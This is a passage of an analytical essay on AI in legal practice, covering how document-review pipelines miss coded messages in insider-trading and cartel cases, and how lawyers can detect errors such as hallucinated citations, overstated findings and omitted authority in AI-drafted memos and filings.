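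The prosecutors don't explain in their statement how investigators worked out the code, but the public record suggests several ways they could have done it. One is that the writers kept forgetting to use it. On 27 June 2022, after asking how the rabbi was feeling, Fensterszaub asked "Should I tell ppl to pull out?" Silverstein asked whether those people were "even", and Fensterszaub assumed so, "based on the current price", which makes sense for a stock but not for a sick rabbi. Two years earlier, Fensterszaub had told another trader outright that Momenta was "a done deal" and that the announcement would come that week or the next. The trader answered that he couldn't trade on inside information, though the fundamentals looked good. A pipeline with ordinary criteria would probably flag that exchange, and a lawyer who then read the rest of Fensterszaub's messages would have a starting point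 for working out the code.

Investigators also had brokerage accounts, phone and travel records, and the law firms' logs of who opened which file. Finance Magnates' *Decade-Long Insider Trading Scheme Exposes Weaknesses in Law Firm and Brokerage Controls* credits the recovery of encrypted messages and an analysis of when people traded.

Investigators also had help from Gershowitz, who is cooperating with the authorities, according to The Forward's *They texted about Torah and mitzvahs. Feds say they were insider trading*. The SEC alleges that Nourafchan told Gershowitz in 2018 how he searched his firm's files for deals, so Gershowitz could describe the scheme from the inside, although there is nothing in these accounts about him translating the code. In March 2024 a federal agent posing as a representative of FINRA, which monitors trading, phoned one of Fensterszaub's brothers about the iRobot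 trade. The brother immediately called Silverstein, and The Forward quotes what he told him, so investigators evidently learned what the two men discussed.

This evidence does not show which clue came first, but it gave the investigators more than the messages to help them work out what "surgery" meant. A law firm reviewing one company's email may have only the messages. Some messages remain unclear even with all these records. In March 2022 Nourafchan, who lives in Los Angeles, wrote to Silverstein in Florida, "Gearing up for a trip to Miami bro." The SEC quotes this in its account of another deal without explaining "trip", which may be code or may mean he was planning to visit a friend. Mondaq's *The Boston Insider Trading Prosecutions* predicts that the defendants will argue that coded language is not enough to prove fraudulent intent.

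### An earlier case with a different kind of code

The same prosecutors had already brought *United States v. Khouadja*, which concerns alleged insider trading in fifteen companies between 2016 and 2024. The law firm Mintz describes the alleged code in Mondaq's *Anatomy Of A Multi-National Insider Trading Case*. SIM cards were "socks", phones were "shoes", money was "greens" and insider trading was "running". Mintz doesn't explain how investigators learned the code either, but it mentions two likely sources, a cooperating witness who supplied the inside information and the years of covert surveillance that the indictment appears to draw on.

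This code replaces one word at a time. A sentence such as "bring greens for the socks" (an invented example) makes little sense, so a careful reader may stop at it. In the Fejal messages, the writers kept up a whole story, in which the rabbi has a doctor, a hospital, and friends who want to donate. When Fensterszaub told one trader that he hoped to learn the date of the surgery, the trader replied, "I am praying!" Every word fits the innocent reading, so a reader has to notice that the story itself is odd.

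A list of code words from one case is also of little use in the next. A search for the Khouadja code would find the message of 17 June 2022 about the rabbi's surgery, but only because Fensterszaub begins it by saying he is "running around on errands", using "running" in its ordinary sense.

Names cause a similar problem. The indictment in *United States of America v. Samy Fadi Khouadja* (2025), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, lists "TT" as an alias of one defendant and "Josh Ge" as an alias of another. In the Fejal case, the SEC explains that "Uda" and "Sruly" are two of the defendants. A model that isn't given the people these names refer to can't connect the messages to them, even if it interprets the rest correctly.

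### How a pipeline can pass over the message

In an invented example, a competition authority is investigating whether two pump makers took turns winning city contracts. A sales manager at one of them writes to a private email address: "Can't do Thursday. You host this time, we'll bring the wine." The address belongs to her counterpart at the rival. The two have agreed that whoever "hosts" will win the next contract and whoever "brings the wine" will submit a bid too high to win.

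The lawyers write criteria that cover prices, bids, city contracts and contact with the rival company. They have no reason to mention dinners. An instruction to keep all contact with the rival would catch this message only if someone has told the system whose address is on it.

A model then reads only this message and labels it "not responsive: dinner plans". That label is sensible given the information the model has. Suppose that one in every 10,000 pairs of people who write to each other about dinner is using a code, and that the slightly odd wording is five times as likely from a coded pair as from people planning a meal. The chance that this message is coded is still only about 1 in 2,000. A reviewer who flagged every message with those odds would mark about 2,000 ordinary dinner messages as responsive for each coded one.

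Because the innocent reading is much more likely, the model will probably reject the message with high confidence, and a lawyer who reads only the borderline documents won't see it.

How the system divides up conversations also matters. If it treats each day of a chat as a separate document, the Fejal exchange of 21 June 2022 about whether the surgery was still scheduled might contain nothing but code, leaving a model very little evidence of what the surgery is. The exchange of 27 June mentions both the rabbi and the "current price", so a model that reads the two days together has a fair chance of working it out.

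Summaries can remove the clues that remain. Some pipelines condense long threads so that a later model can combine facts from many documents. A fair summary of forty messages between the two sales managers might be "they exchange family news and arrange dinners", which leaves out the dates, who hosts and who brings the wine. The later model may have a full calendar of the city's contracts but no details from the messages to match against it. A longer summary won't necessarily help, because the model writing it has no basis for choosing which odd details to keep. It would be safer to store the date, sender, recipient and exact words next to the summary, where a later step can find them.

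Those details change the calculation. Suppose the city awarded six contracts, and the two managers wrote about dinner in the two days before every deadline. If any given two-day period has a one in eight chance of including such a message, and the six periods are independent, all six would match by accident about once in 262,000 times. If a pair using the code would always write before a deadline, the chance that these two have a code rises from the original 1 in 10,000 to about 96 percent, even without counting the odd wording.

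However, this only works for a suspicion someone already has. A system that tried a million combinations of correspondents and everyday words against the six deadlines would produce, on average, about four perfect matches by chance, and a person would have to investigate each one.

### What a lawyer can do with it

A lawyer who finds the dinner message, perhaps because she is reading one manager's mailbox from start to finish, can first check whether it makes sense for the people involved. If the manager has no dinner in her diary that Thursday, or lives five hours' drive from her friend, the message needs an explanation.

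This check would not have helped much in the Fejal case. The SEC describes Fensterszaub as a medical doctor, so a question from him about surgery would not seem odd. The group's other messages mention afternoon prayers, a ritual bath and Passover, so a reference to a rabbi would fit in too. How people treat the supposed patient is a better clue. Fensterszaub once mentioned a friend who wanted to donate towards the surgery but wished to know the date first. A donor might well ask about the date, but making the gift depend on it is strange. In a real medical emergency, somebody would probably also use the rabbi's name eventually.

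The lawyer can also ask a witness, "Who hosted, and where?" Someone who went to the dinner can answer easily, and the lawyer can check the answer against a diary or a receipt. It is usually better to collect the other messages first, because a witness who learns that the lawyer has noticed one dinner can prepare a story about it. It is much harder to explain six dinners that each came before a deadline.

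To collect them, she searches for "host", "wine" and "dinner" across all people and dates, including documents that the pipeline set aside or that search terms removed earlier. She also needs the innocent uses, because the suspicion weakens if the manager writes to everyone about dinners or if the dinners are as common in months without a contract.

If the suspicion holds, she rewrites the criteria and runs them again on the whole collection. Adding "'host' may mean win a contract" would cover this message, but people don't use the same word every time. A search for "flight" would have missed three of Fensterszaub's messages. On the morning that the software company SailPoint announced its sale, earlier than the traders expected, he told his brother "Ship just sailed!!!" and told Silverstein that they had just arrived at the airport to watch the plane take off. In June 2022 he wrote that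 they could not miss "this boat".

A code word can also have more than one meaning. In the SEC's account, "flight" is a tip in some messages and the public announcement of a deal in others. According to The Forward, a merger was a "flight to Israel". So the new criteria should include patterns as well as words. One such pattern is any social arrangement between these two people within a week of a deadline. This will also return messages about real dinners, but with only two people and six deadlines, a lawyer can read all the results.

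### Whether people do better

*The AI Blind Spot* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, uses the Fejal case as a warning and says that generative models "may still struggle to identify coded references, sarcasm, humor, or slang". The firm believes a human investigator would be more likely to admit not knowing what the terms meant and to want to find out more.

Freshfields reports no test of this claim. The public accounts of the case don't indicate that an AI tool read the messages and missed the code, so the case isn't a test either. The comparisons on the opioid files and the regulator's subpoena don't give separate results for coded messages. The claim is plausible, as the dinner example illustrates, but it compares a tool working through a pile of documents with an investigator who has time to be curious.

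The investigator in Freshfields' comparison works under better conditions than first-pass reviewers do, and some of his advantage over the tool may come from those conditions. In the opioid study, first-pass reviewers worked quickly and rejected many documents that the expert wanted, though most of those documents were presumably written in plain language. A contract lawyer briefed on bids and prices would very likely code the dinner message as not responsive. If she did wonder about it, she might have nobody to ask, and she might never see the other five messages because they went to other reviewers.

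Solved cases also make codes look easier to spot than they are. Anyone who reads "How's the rabbi?" in a press release about insider trading already knows that there is a code and roughly what it means. Prosecutors also choose what to print. The U.S. Attorney's Office and the SEC both published the exchange of late June 2022, but each included lines that the other left out, and a few lines appear in a different order. A reviewer would have seen the exchange among everything else these relatives wrote to each other. Court papers include only codes that were discovered, so nobody can use them to calculate what share of codes human readers notice.

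The fact that the alleged scheme lasted a decade is poor evidence in the other direction, because most of the people who might have stopped it, such as those at the law firms and stock exchanges, presumably couldn't see the messages.

Slang, sarcasm and private codes also require different skills to understand. The Fejal messages contain "bissel" (Yiddish for "a little bit"), "refuah" (Hebrew for "healing") and some Spanish, all of which the SEC translates for the court. Because slang is public, a language model's training data probably included such words, while a contract reviewer may not know them. Neither has an advantage at the start with a private code, because only the people who agreed on it knew what it meant. A model could therefore do very well on a test of slang or sarcasm and still take the code word "surgery" literally.

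Software may be better than people at detecting some coded messages. When one trader couldn't remember which company to buy, according to The Forward, an alleged co-conspirator sent him four names: Menachem, Nachman, Tuvya and Vladmir. The initials spell MNTV, the stock symbol of the survey company Momentive. A tired reader could mistake the names for a guest list. Software can compare the initials of every short list of names with every stock symbol in seconds, if someone thinks to ask for it. It can also compare how people use a word, for example by listing every mention of "flight" in a collection and removing those that match a booking or an expense claim. No person could remember 200,000 documents well enough to do this, and a pipeline that only labels documents one by one doesn't make the comparison either.

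A firm can try to make the model flag references it can't explain, as Freshfields' imagined investigator does. The review criteria can include a category for them, so that the model doesn't have to choose between "responsive" and "dinner plans". Many messages would fall into this category, because private correspondence is full of things an outsider can't follow. If 5 percent of 100,000 messages did, a lawyer spending a minute on each would need about 83 hours. Limiting the category to a few people and the weeks around important dates would greatly reduce that time, but it could miss someone nobody suspects yet.

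A firm could test this directly without much difficulty. It could write 60 coded conversations and an innocent version of each, in which the surgery or the dinner is real, and hide them all in an old collection along with the diary entries and deal dates needed to tell them apart. It would then give the same criteria and background to the tool and to reviewers working at their normal speed. Without the innocent versions, a reviewer who flagged every mention of a rabbi would get a perfect score. If the tool found 30 of the 60 coded conversations, the 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate would still run from about 37 to 63 percent.

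The codes would have to be new, because the Fejal messages have been in the news since May 2026 and a model trained after that may recognise the rabbi. Codes that lawyers invent may be easier or harder to spot than those that criminals use, so the test would be more useful for comparing people with machines than for predicting how many real codes either would find.

### Evidence that is not in the collection

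Neither a lawyer nor a tool can find a message that nobody collected. Freshfields mentions deleted and archived material, as well as conversations on platforms the company doesn't monitor. Recall and elusion don't account for uncollected messages, so a review could score perfectly on both and still miss the most important conversation in the case.

In the Fejal case, prosecutors allege that the defendants used burner phones and encrypted apps, and that they switched off their devices or left them elsewhere when they met. The SEC alleges that one man gave another a tip at a casino in Florida. It also alleges that in May 2024 Gershowitz met Nourafchan's partner in a New York bookstore and told him about the possible sale of the insurer Enstar. If that is how it happened, there may be no document containing the tip, and someone who was there would have to describe the meeting.

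Written messages may still show where the unrecorded conversations took place. A pipeline that judges "Call me when you have a moment" on its own will set it aside, but the SEC repeatedly relies on messages and calls of this kind. One trader allegedly began buying iRobot options less than 20 minutes after a phone call with Silverstein. In August 2020, Fensterszaub wrote to a colleague on WhatsApp, "Check your AOL email. I just sent you something." The next day, the colleague bought more options in Momenta. A reviewer who has only the WhatsApp messages can learn from this one that another mailbox exists and that somebody should ask for it.

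Software can help find such gaps by listing replies whose original message is missing, mentions of attachments that nobody collected, and suggestions to continue on another app. It can also flag unusual breaks in communication. If the two pump managers normally exchange 20 messages a week but none in the week before each contract deadline, they may have been on holiday, deleted the messages or moved to another channel. The collected messages can't show which, but phone records or the managers themselves might. A lawyer can also ask before the collection starts which phones, accounts and apps each person used. This takes little effort, although people with something to hide may leave out the relevant account.

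Information from witness interviews reaches the pipeline only if somebody writes it into the criteria or adds the interview notes to the files. If a witness in the pump case explains the dinner code to a lawyer over the phone, the model won't have that explanation, even if it has processed every email. Once the lawyer adds it, the model can apply it to every document, including those it has already set aside.

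But a witness can be mistaken or lying, and Freshfields warns that a tool may give sources the wrong weight, for instance by discounting an incriminating email because its author later claimed not to have meant it. If the manager insists that the dinners were only dinners, the file should record this as her claim, with its date and the fact that she already knew about the investigation. If the criteria treat it as fact, the pipeline may set aside all six messages again.

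## Errors in legal memos and court filings

After a pipeline sorts the documents, an AI tool may well write the first draft of a client memo or court motion about them. Two kinds of evidence bear on the errors in such writing. Some researchers have given lawyers and AI tools the same task separately, which shows what each gets wrong alone. Court decisions and press reports record errors that lawyers filed, so they show some of what got past lawyers' review. Neither kind measures how often lawyers find the mistakes in drafts they check. Measuring that requires an experiment in which the researchers know in advance where the mistakes are.

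### Contract drafts by lawyers and by AI tools

In September 2025 the community project LegalBenchmarks.ai published *Benchmarking Humans & AI in Contract Drafting*. According to the legal technology blog LawSites, 13 AI tools and a group of in-house commercial lawyers with an average of ten years' experience did the same 30 drafting tasks. The lawyers produced reliable drafts 56.7 percent of the time and the tools about 57 percent. The best tool, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 73.3 percent and the best lawyer 70 percent.

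Those two top scores are 22 and 21 drafts out of 30, so the best tool beat the best lawyer by a single task. The human average also seems to rest on very few people. The study graded 450 drafts, and 13 tools writing one draft per task account for 390 of them, which leaves 60 by lawyers, or two per task. (Two lawyers who each did all 30 tasks, with 21 and 13 reliable drafts, would produce exactly the published figures.)

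Some tasks carried a high legal risk, such as one that asked for a penalty clause that a New York court might refuse to enforce. On these tasks, the specialised legal tools added an explicit warning to 83 percent of their drafts and the general tools to 55 percent, while the lawyers added none. The researchers conclude that the lawyers missed these risks "entirely", but the drafts can't prove that, because a lawyer may send the clause a client asks for and raise the problem by phone. The researchers could have checked by asking the lawyers afterwards whether a court would enforce what they had written. LawSites also doesn't report how often the tools warned about clauses that had nothing wrong with them, which matters because a tool that attached a warning to everything would have scored 100 percent.

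The grading also has a weakness. HumanSignal's *How Legalbenchmarks.ai Built a Domain-Specific AI Benchmark*, an article by the company that supplied the grading software, explains that two language models judged whether each draft followed the instructions, got the facts right and applied the correct law. Legal experts settled disagreements between the models and made spot checks. Because language models often make the same mistakes, both could pass a bad draft, which an expert would then see only in a spot check.

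The individual errors are more informative than the totals. In one task, the penalty was 10 percent, and every tool copied the figure correctly, but one lawyer typed 9. Another task required the drafter to combine a template, a term sheet and some emails, and to take the company's details from a screenshot. Only the human lawyer got all the details right. Comparing the lawyer's draft with a tool's would have exposed the error in both tasks, but the study did not try this. The lawyers were also better at working out what the client wanted and avoiding needless concessions to the other side. A needless concession looks like a normal clause, so searching the finished contract would not reveal it.

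### Legal research

In October 2025, the AI evaluation company Vals AI compared four products (Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT) with a group of lawyers on legal research, using 200 questions about US law (*VLAIR*, 2025). The lawyers represented traditional manual research, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Accuracy, meaning a substantively correct answer with no incorrect elements, made up half of the score. The rest depended on whether valid sources supported the answer and whether it was clear enough to send to a client, as Scott reports for the news site Legal Cheek. All four products outscored the lawyers and finished within four points of each other.

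Alexi, which sells one of the four tools, advertises that its tool was 80 percent accurate, compared with 71 percent for the lawyers. With 200 questions, each scored right or wrong, the nine-point gap has a margin of error of about eight points. The tool was probably more accurate than the lawyers, but it is unclear by how much.

The tool's 80 percent accuracy means that about 40 of its 200 answers contained an error, and the lawyers' 71 percent means that about 58 of theirs did. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 12 questions, and exactly one would be wrong on about 75. A lawyer who answered every question before reading the tool's answer would then see a disagreement in most of the cases where either had made a mistake. But the headline scores don't show how often both were wrong on the same question, so 12 could be a serious underestimate. According to *AI Tools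 Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*, the tools struggled with questions that involved several jurisdictions or a specific citation. Many lawyers would presumably find questions about several jurisdictions hard too.

The legal tools scored six points higher than ChatGPT on valid sources. Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine* describes this as important because lawyers have to verify the output. A working reference at least gives them a place to start.

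Vendors chose whether to take part, which limits the result. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) notes that major vendors stayed away and that at least one took part but did not want its results published. If vendors withdraw poor scores, the published ones will look better than the market as a whole. More broadly, *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) finds that little information exists on how well the widely marketed legal tools perform. In Vals AI's first report, from February 2025, lawyers still did better than the tools at editing contracts and at research in EDGAR, the database of US company filings. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that the tools did better on easy cases and fell short on complex ones.

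In a newer study, published in May 2026, 16 law professors compared AI answers with their colleagues', according to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*. ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds* reports that the professors, from 14 law schools, wrote and answered 40 questions of the kind that first-year students ask about contracts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and another Google tool, NotebookLM, answered the same questions. In nearly 3,000 blind comparisons, the professors preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's 75 percent of the time. They flagged 12 percent of their colleagues' answers and 3.5 percent of the AI's as harmful to a student's learning.

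Blind grading by experts is a much better design than grading by language models. But the questions came from a first-year course, and the professor judging an answer usually knew the subject thoroughly, unlike a lawyer reading a memo on unfamiliar law.

### A model that kept recommending charges

A memo can get most of its facts right and still reach a conclusion those facts don't support. Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) tested this in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, using memos in which prosecutors recommend whether to charge a suspect. They took 20 real police reports of shoplifting and drug offences from Buffalo, Seattle and Oklahoma City, and wrote a second version of each that contained a legal flaw. Eight of the flaws were minor, such as a small inconsistency. Four were moderate problems with the evidence, and eight were severe enough to undermine the whole case.

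GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, then wrote a memo on every version and scored the case out of 100. A score above 50 meant a recommendation to charge, and one below 50 meant a recommendation of dismissal or a diversion programme. The researchers used a short prompt and a detailed one, each in a prosecutor's version and a defence lawyer's. They used 30 different suspect names per report and ran each combination 30 times, which produced over 144,000 responses. The table shows the average scores that their published regression implies.

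| Prompt | No flaw | Minor flaw | Moderate flaw | Severe flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, prosecutor | 88 | 85 | 85 | 60 |
| Short, defence lawyer | 85 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| Detailed, prosecutor | 80 | 76 | 74 | 49 |
| Detailed, defence lawyer | 74 | 70 | 68 | 39 |

A minor flaw should not change the score much, since the study defines it as one that leaves the core evidence intact. The results for moderate flaws are more worrying, because these flaws could create reasonable doubt but lowered the average score by at most six points. With the short prompts, the model on average still recommended charges in cases with a severe flaw.

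With detailed prompts, the model's memos mentioned more of the legal problems. But the memos did not always give any weight to the problems they mentioned, and the scores fell substantially only when the flaw was severe. In one memo for a defence lawyer, the model predicted that the prosecution would probably go ahead with a drug case, even though the memo mentioned that the substance had not tested positive for cocaine. In another, about shoplifting, it ignored a statement in the police report that the suspects had paid for the items. A lawyer could catch the first mistake by reading the memo alone, because the prediction doesn't fit a fact the memo mentions, but would have to read the police report to catch the second.

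The study has several limits. In the defence prompts, the researchers asked what the prosecutor was likely to do, so a high score may be a reasonable forecast even when the charge would be unjustified. To check whether a memo mentioned a flaw, they searched it for terms such as "negative test", "footage" and "weak". This method will miss some mentions and miscount others. No prosecutors scored the same reports. Pulvino and colleagues point out that the model gave an average of 70.9 to a case about $13 of shoplifted goods, which many American prosecutors would now drop or divert. Others would charge it, so this score reflects a policy choice as well as legal reasoning.

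Freshfields uses the study to warn about current tools and quotes its finding that only "the rare combination" of a severe flaw and a detailed, defence-oriented prompt tempered the model. But in the study's figures, a severe flaw also lowered the result for the detailed prosecutor's prompt from 80 to 49. Freshfields doesn't mention which model was tested, and results from a 2023 model are weak evidence about the systems that firms use in late 2026.

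Some newer evidence suggests that the difficulty remains. *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, from May 2026, reports that leading models do significantly worse at predicting prosecutors' decisions than at the usual test of predicting court judgments, which contains only cases that a prosecutor chose to bring. Pulvino and colleagues suspect that the models' training data has a similar gap, since a case that ends in dismissal or diversion usually leaves fewer documents than a prosecution does. If they are right, a model has been trained on many arguments for charging people and relatively few for letting them go, and a supervising lawyer should expect its mistakes to favor charging.

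### Two incidents from 2026

In April 2026 the New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a federal bankruptcy judge in Manhattan for a motion that contained invented citations and other errors. Mondaq reports that lawyers at the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors, and that AI was the stated cause of some of them. Seven months earlier, Boies Schiller had apologised for AI-generated citation errors in its own brief. Opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up every case in a filing, and they aren't biased in the draft's favour.

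The following month, the British firm Pinsent Masons reported itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales. It had filed submissions containing AI hallucinations in an insolvency case, and a judge called its conduct "cavalier". The firm then used AI to write a letter explaining what had happened, and the letter misapplied the law.

Mondaq's account doesn't identify who read either filing before it left the firm or which internal check failed. Perhaps nobody looked up the citations, someone looked up only a few, or someone checked them all and a later step changed the text. Each of these would call for a different remedy. An incident at Latham & Watkins in May 2025 shows how a later step can introduce errors. The firm was defending Anthropic in a copyright case and used Anthropic's model Claude to format the citations in an expert's declaration.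 Claude gave a real source an invented title and invented authors. A lawyer who had verified that source before the formatting step would have found nothing wrong with it. A firm can avoid this by checking citations after the last tool has edited the document.

Maurice Allen, a recruiter who worked at several large firms, told Mondaq that such errors are a failure of basic quality control and "very easy to check". This is fair for an invented case, since checking whether a cited case exists takes a minute or two. It's less convincing for the Pinsent Masons letter, which contained a legal mistake even though the firm already knew that AI had misled it once. Checking whether a letter applies the law correctly requires knowing or researching the law. Michael Evans, a reputation consultant, adds that firms often give AI work to junior lawyers, who are the least likely to spot subtle errors.

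### What the Charlotin database can show

The best-known record of such incidents is the database of Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, who began it in April 2025. Williams gives its size in 2026 as over 2,293 incidents. Most involve people who represent themselves. On 2 June 2026, according to Mondaq, the database held nearly 600 instances involving lawyers, and more than 460 of those had led to professional sanctions. In February it had grown by about five entries a day. (TechTarget's *AI in law offices* writes of more than 1,700 cases in which lawyers filed AI-generated errors. That is almost three times Charlotin's figure for lawyers, and may include people without one.)

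Charlotin includes a case only if a court or tribunal has found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. This keeps the entries reliable but excludes many errors. There is no entry if a partner deletes an invented case before filing, or if an opponent points it out and the firm corrects it without a ruling. Errors in client memos are excluded because they never come before a judge. Leaving an important case out of a filing doesn't qualify either, even if the judge notices, because an omission isn't hallucinated material.

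The database therefore can't show how often review works. Suppose lawyers reviewed 60,000 drafts with an invented citation and caught 99 percent of them. The other 600 would reach a court. The same number would reach a court if lawyers reviewed 1,200 such drafts and caught half. The database would look the same in both cases, even if the courts noticed every invented citation. Growth in the number of entries doesn't prove that lawyers have become careless either, because more of them may be using AI, and more opponents and judges may be looking for its mistakes.

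Tests of the tools suggest that many errors are never recorded. Williams cites studies in which general-purpose models answered 58 to 82 percent of questions about case law incorrectly, and commercial research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to 17 to 33 percent. Those tests involved older systems, but even at a much lower error rate, lawyers would have come across far more than 600 errors. Either lawyers caught nearly all of them or many went unnoticed, and the available records don't show which.

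The kind of error may also be changing. James Rubinowitz, a trial lawyer who teaches at Cardozo School of Law, told TechTarget, without giving figures, that more sophisticated systems "cite real cases but hallucinate the findings". If he is right, a fall in invented citations could be misleading, because the errors that replaced them would be harder to find.

### Why an invented case is the easier error to catch

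Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a cited case exists without judging the merits, and software can do much of this checking. To catch the other errors, the checker has to compare the draft with something outside it.

Suppose the factory's lawyers in the pump case receive a memo with this sentence: "The manufacturer knew before the sale that its seals were defective." It links to the test engineer's email about the March batch "weeping again at 80 degrees". The email is real and may be quoted accurately, but it shows only that one engineer told a purchasing manager about leaks in one batch at one temperature, and that this was not the first time. The claim also rests on the assumptions that the seals should have withstood 80 degrees and that the factory's pumps contained seals from the March batch. A busy reader who clicks on the link will see an email about leaking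 seals and probably move on. Freshfields warns that models may overstate findings like this in interview memos and investigation reports, and give a definite answer when "it depends" would be better.

One-sided framing can survive even a careful check of every sentence. Imagine that a week after the engineer's email, a colleague reported that the seals had passed a second test. If the memo quotes the first email and omits the second, each of its statements may be true and have a source, but the client will think the case is stronger than it is. In some memos, no reader of a single document could detect the slant at all. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) warns that police summaries could differ in emphasis depending on the subject's gender, as researchers have found in summaries of health records. Someone who reads one summary has nothing to compare it with. The difference appears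 only if the same facts go through the tool twice with the gender changed, as Pulvino and colleagues did with names and race. (They found almost no difference by race.)

Omitted law is even harder to catch. The memo might cover what the pump maker knew very thoroughly but never mention that, in nearly every American state, a buyer who waits too long to complain about defective goods can lose any remedy. That rule could decide the case if the factory ran the leaking pumps for two years before writing to the maker. Williams reports that a New York judge sees a related fault, which the judge calls "jurisdictional slippage", as a major problem in AI-generated filings. An example would be a filing that ignores the controlling decisions of the state's Appellate Division. New York divides that court into four departments, and a trial judge must follow the department that covers the judge's own county.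 In a Rochester case, a tool can therefore cite a real decision from Manhattan and summarise it correctly, even though a contrary decision binds the trial court.

An opponent will often find these errors in a court filing, because opponents look for adverse cases that the filing leaves out. No opponent reads a memo to a client, so if the memo wrongly advises the factory that its claim is weak, the factory may settle for too little and nobody will ever test the advice.

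Time pressure also pushes lawyers towards the easiest check. If a memo cites 20 cases and each takes two minutes to look up, a lawyer can confirm in 40 minutes that they all exist. Reading the relevant part of each decision, at 15 minutes each, takes five hours. Redoing the research from scratch might take a day or more, and the tool would then have saved very little time. In a LegalBenchmarks.ai survey of 72 lawyers who use AI, 35 percent said easier verification would most increase their use of it, while 21 percent said better accuracy would. In the same survey, 55 percent were comfortable with accuracy below 90 percent, which is reasonable only if somebody finds the remaining errors.

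### Checks that can find the other errors

To find omitted law, a lawyer can do some independent research before opening the draft. In the pump case, she might spend an hour listing the issues she expects and the leading authority on each. If her list includes the buyer's duty to complain in time and the memo doesn't, she has found the omission. A lawyer who reads the memo first will tend to think about the case in the memo's terms. She may find several more decisions on what manufacturers know without ever thinking about the buyer's delay. The New York City Bar Association advised lawyers in 2024 to supplement AI research with human research, according to Williams, but human research that starts from the tool's list of issues is much less independent.

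A reviewing lawyer won't find everything in an hour's research. She may miss the same point as the tool, particularly if both relied on the same database and read the top results. Her research works best for controlling law, because she can identify which court binds the judge on each main proposition and then search that court's decisions directly.

Arguing the other side is better suited to catching one-sided framing. A lawyer who writes the pump maker's best answer to the memo has a reason to look for the second seal test. Freshfields recommends a similar habit of asking, "but what if I'm wrong?" A firm can also ask an AI tool for the opposing argument, but changing the role in the prompt may achieve little. In the study of charging memos, switching from the prosecutor's side to the defence lowered the average score by only about seven points when the prompt was detailed and the case had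 no flaw. Both versions dealt with the prosecutor's decision, so a more direct instruction, such as "write the motion to dismiss", might have produced a more useful document, but the researchers didn't test one.

Conversation can also expose weak reasoning. Ron Harper, who runs a paralegal firm in Ontario, told TechTarget that he has seen defendants file polished AI-written motions and then be unable to answer when the justice asked why they had chosen one argument over another. A partner can ask an associate who submits a memo the same question. An associate who did the reading should be able to name the rejected arguments.

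To catch overstated findings, the lawyer has to trace each claim to its source and compare the strength of the wording. Before rereading the memo's sentence, it helps to write down what the source alone would justify. From the engineer's email, she might write "one engineer reported repeated leaks in one batch", which is clearly weaker than "the manufacturer knew". With a court decision, she also needs to read the text around the quotation, because judges usually summarise the losing side's argument before rejecting it, and an accurate quotation may come from that summary. Tracing claims this way will catch invented cases, misstated holdings and exaggeration, but not omissions, because an omission leaves no claim to trace.

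| Error | Does the case or document exist? | Trace each claim | Argue the other side | Research before reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Misstated holding | No | Yes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Overstated finding | No | Yes | Often | Sometimes |
| One-sided framing | No | No | Often | Sometimes |
| Omitted authority | No | No | Sometimes | Often |

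These entries follow from how each check works, and nobody has measured them on legal memos. A firm could start collecting such figures by keeping the tool's first draft, as California law already requires for police reports that officers write with AI. The firm could then compare that draft with the version it sends out and count the errors its lawyers corrected, which the Charlotin database can't include. It still couldn't count the errors they missed.

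### Asking an AI to criticise the draft

A lawyer with little time may ask an AI tool to find the weak points in a memo. When the Australian lawyer Guttenbeil (2026) does this with his strongest documents, he reports in *Hallucinated scepticism*, the tool invents flaws "almost every time". The criticism looks rigorous until he questions the tool about it. He considers this a hazard for people who don't know the subject well enough to see through it.

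This is one practitioner's experience, and he gives no count and doesn't name the tools. His choice of documents probably makes the problem look worse. If a document has one real flaw and the tool returns eight objections, at least seven must be wrong or trivial. More of the eight might be sound if the draft were poor. But asking a tool to tear a document apart implies that the document has faults, and the tool will usually produce some. The Indiana employment case, in which an AI program found fault with every one of Walmart's discovery responses, fits this pattern.

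A false objection is usually less dangerous than a missed flaw, because the lawyer can see it and investigate. But refuting it takes time, and a lawyer who can't refute it may weaken a correct memo. For example, American courts generally admit an employee's statement about their own work against the employer, but if the tool flags the engineer's email as inadmissible hearsay, an inexperienced associate might cut the best evidence in the case from the memo. After rejecting many false objections, a lawyer may also dismiss a correct one.

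The wording of the request may help. A lawyer can ask whether the memo has any serious flaw and say that "none" is an acceptable answer. She can also require each objection to cite the sentence it disputes and a source that contradicts it, so she can check the source instead of debating with the tool. She can ignore any objection without a source, such as a complaint that the analysis "lacks nuance".

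A firm can run a small test to find out how far to trust such a critic. The firm takes 20 finished memos that a senior lawyer has checked thoroughly and plants one error in a copy of each, such as omitting a controlling case or exaggerating a finding. The tool then criticises all 40 without being told which ones were altered. If it identifies the planted error in 15 of the 20 altered copies but also claims a serious flaw in 18 of the 20 clean memos, its verdict that a memo is flawed is almost useless. Its specific objections could still be worth reading if the lawyer has time to check them all.

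## Experiments with people checking AI output

Researchers running an experiment have an answer key and can give the same case to one group with AI advice and another without it, so they can count the mistakes people catch as well as those they miss. The most detailed experiment of this kind in law concerns consumer debts in Los Angeles.

### Default judgments in Los Angeles

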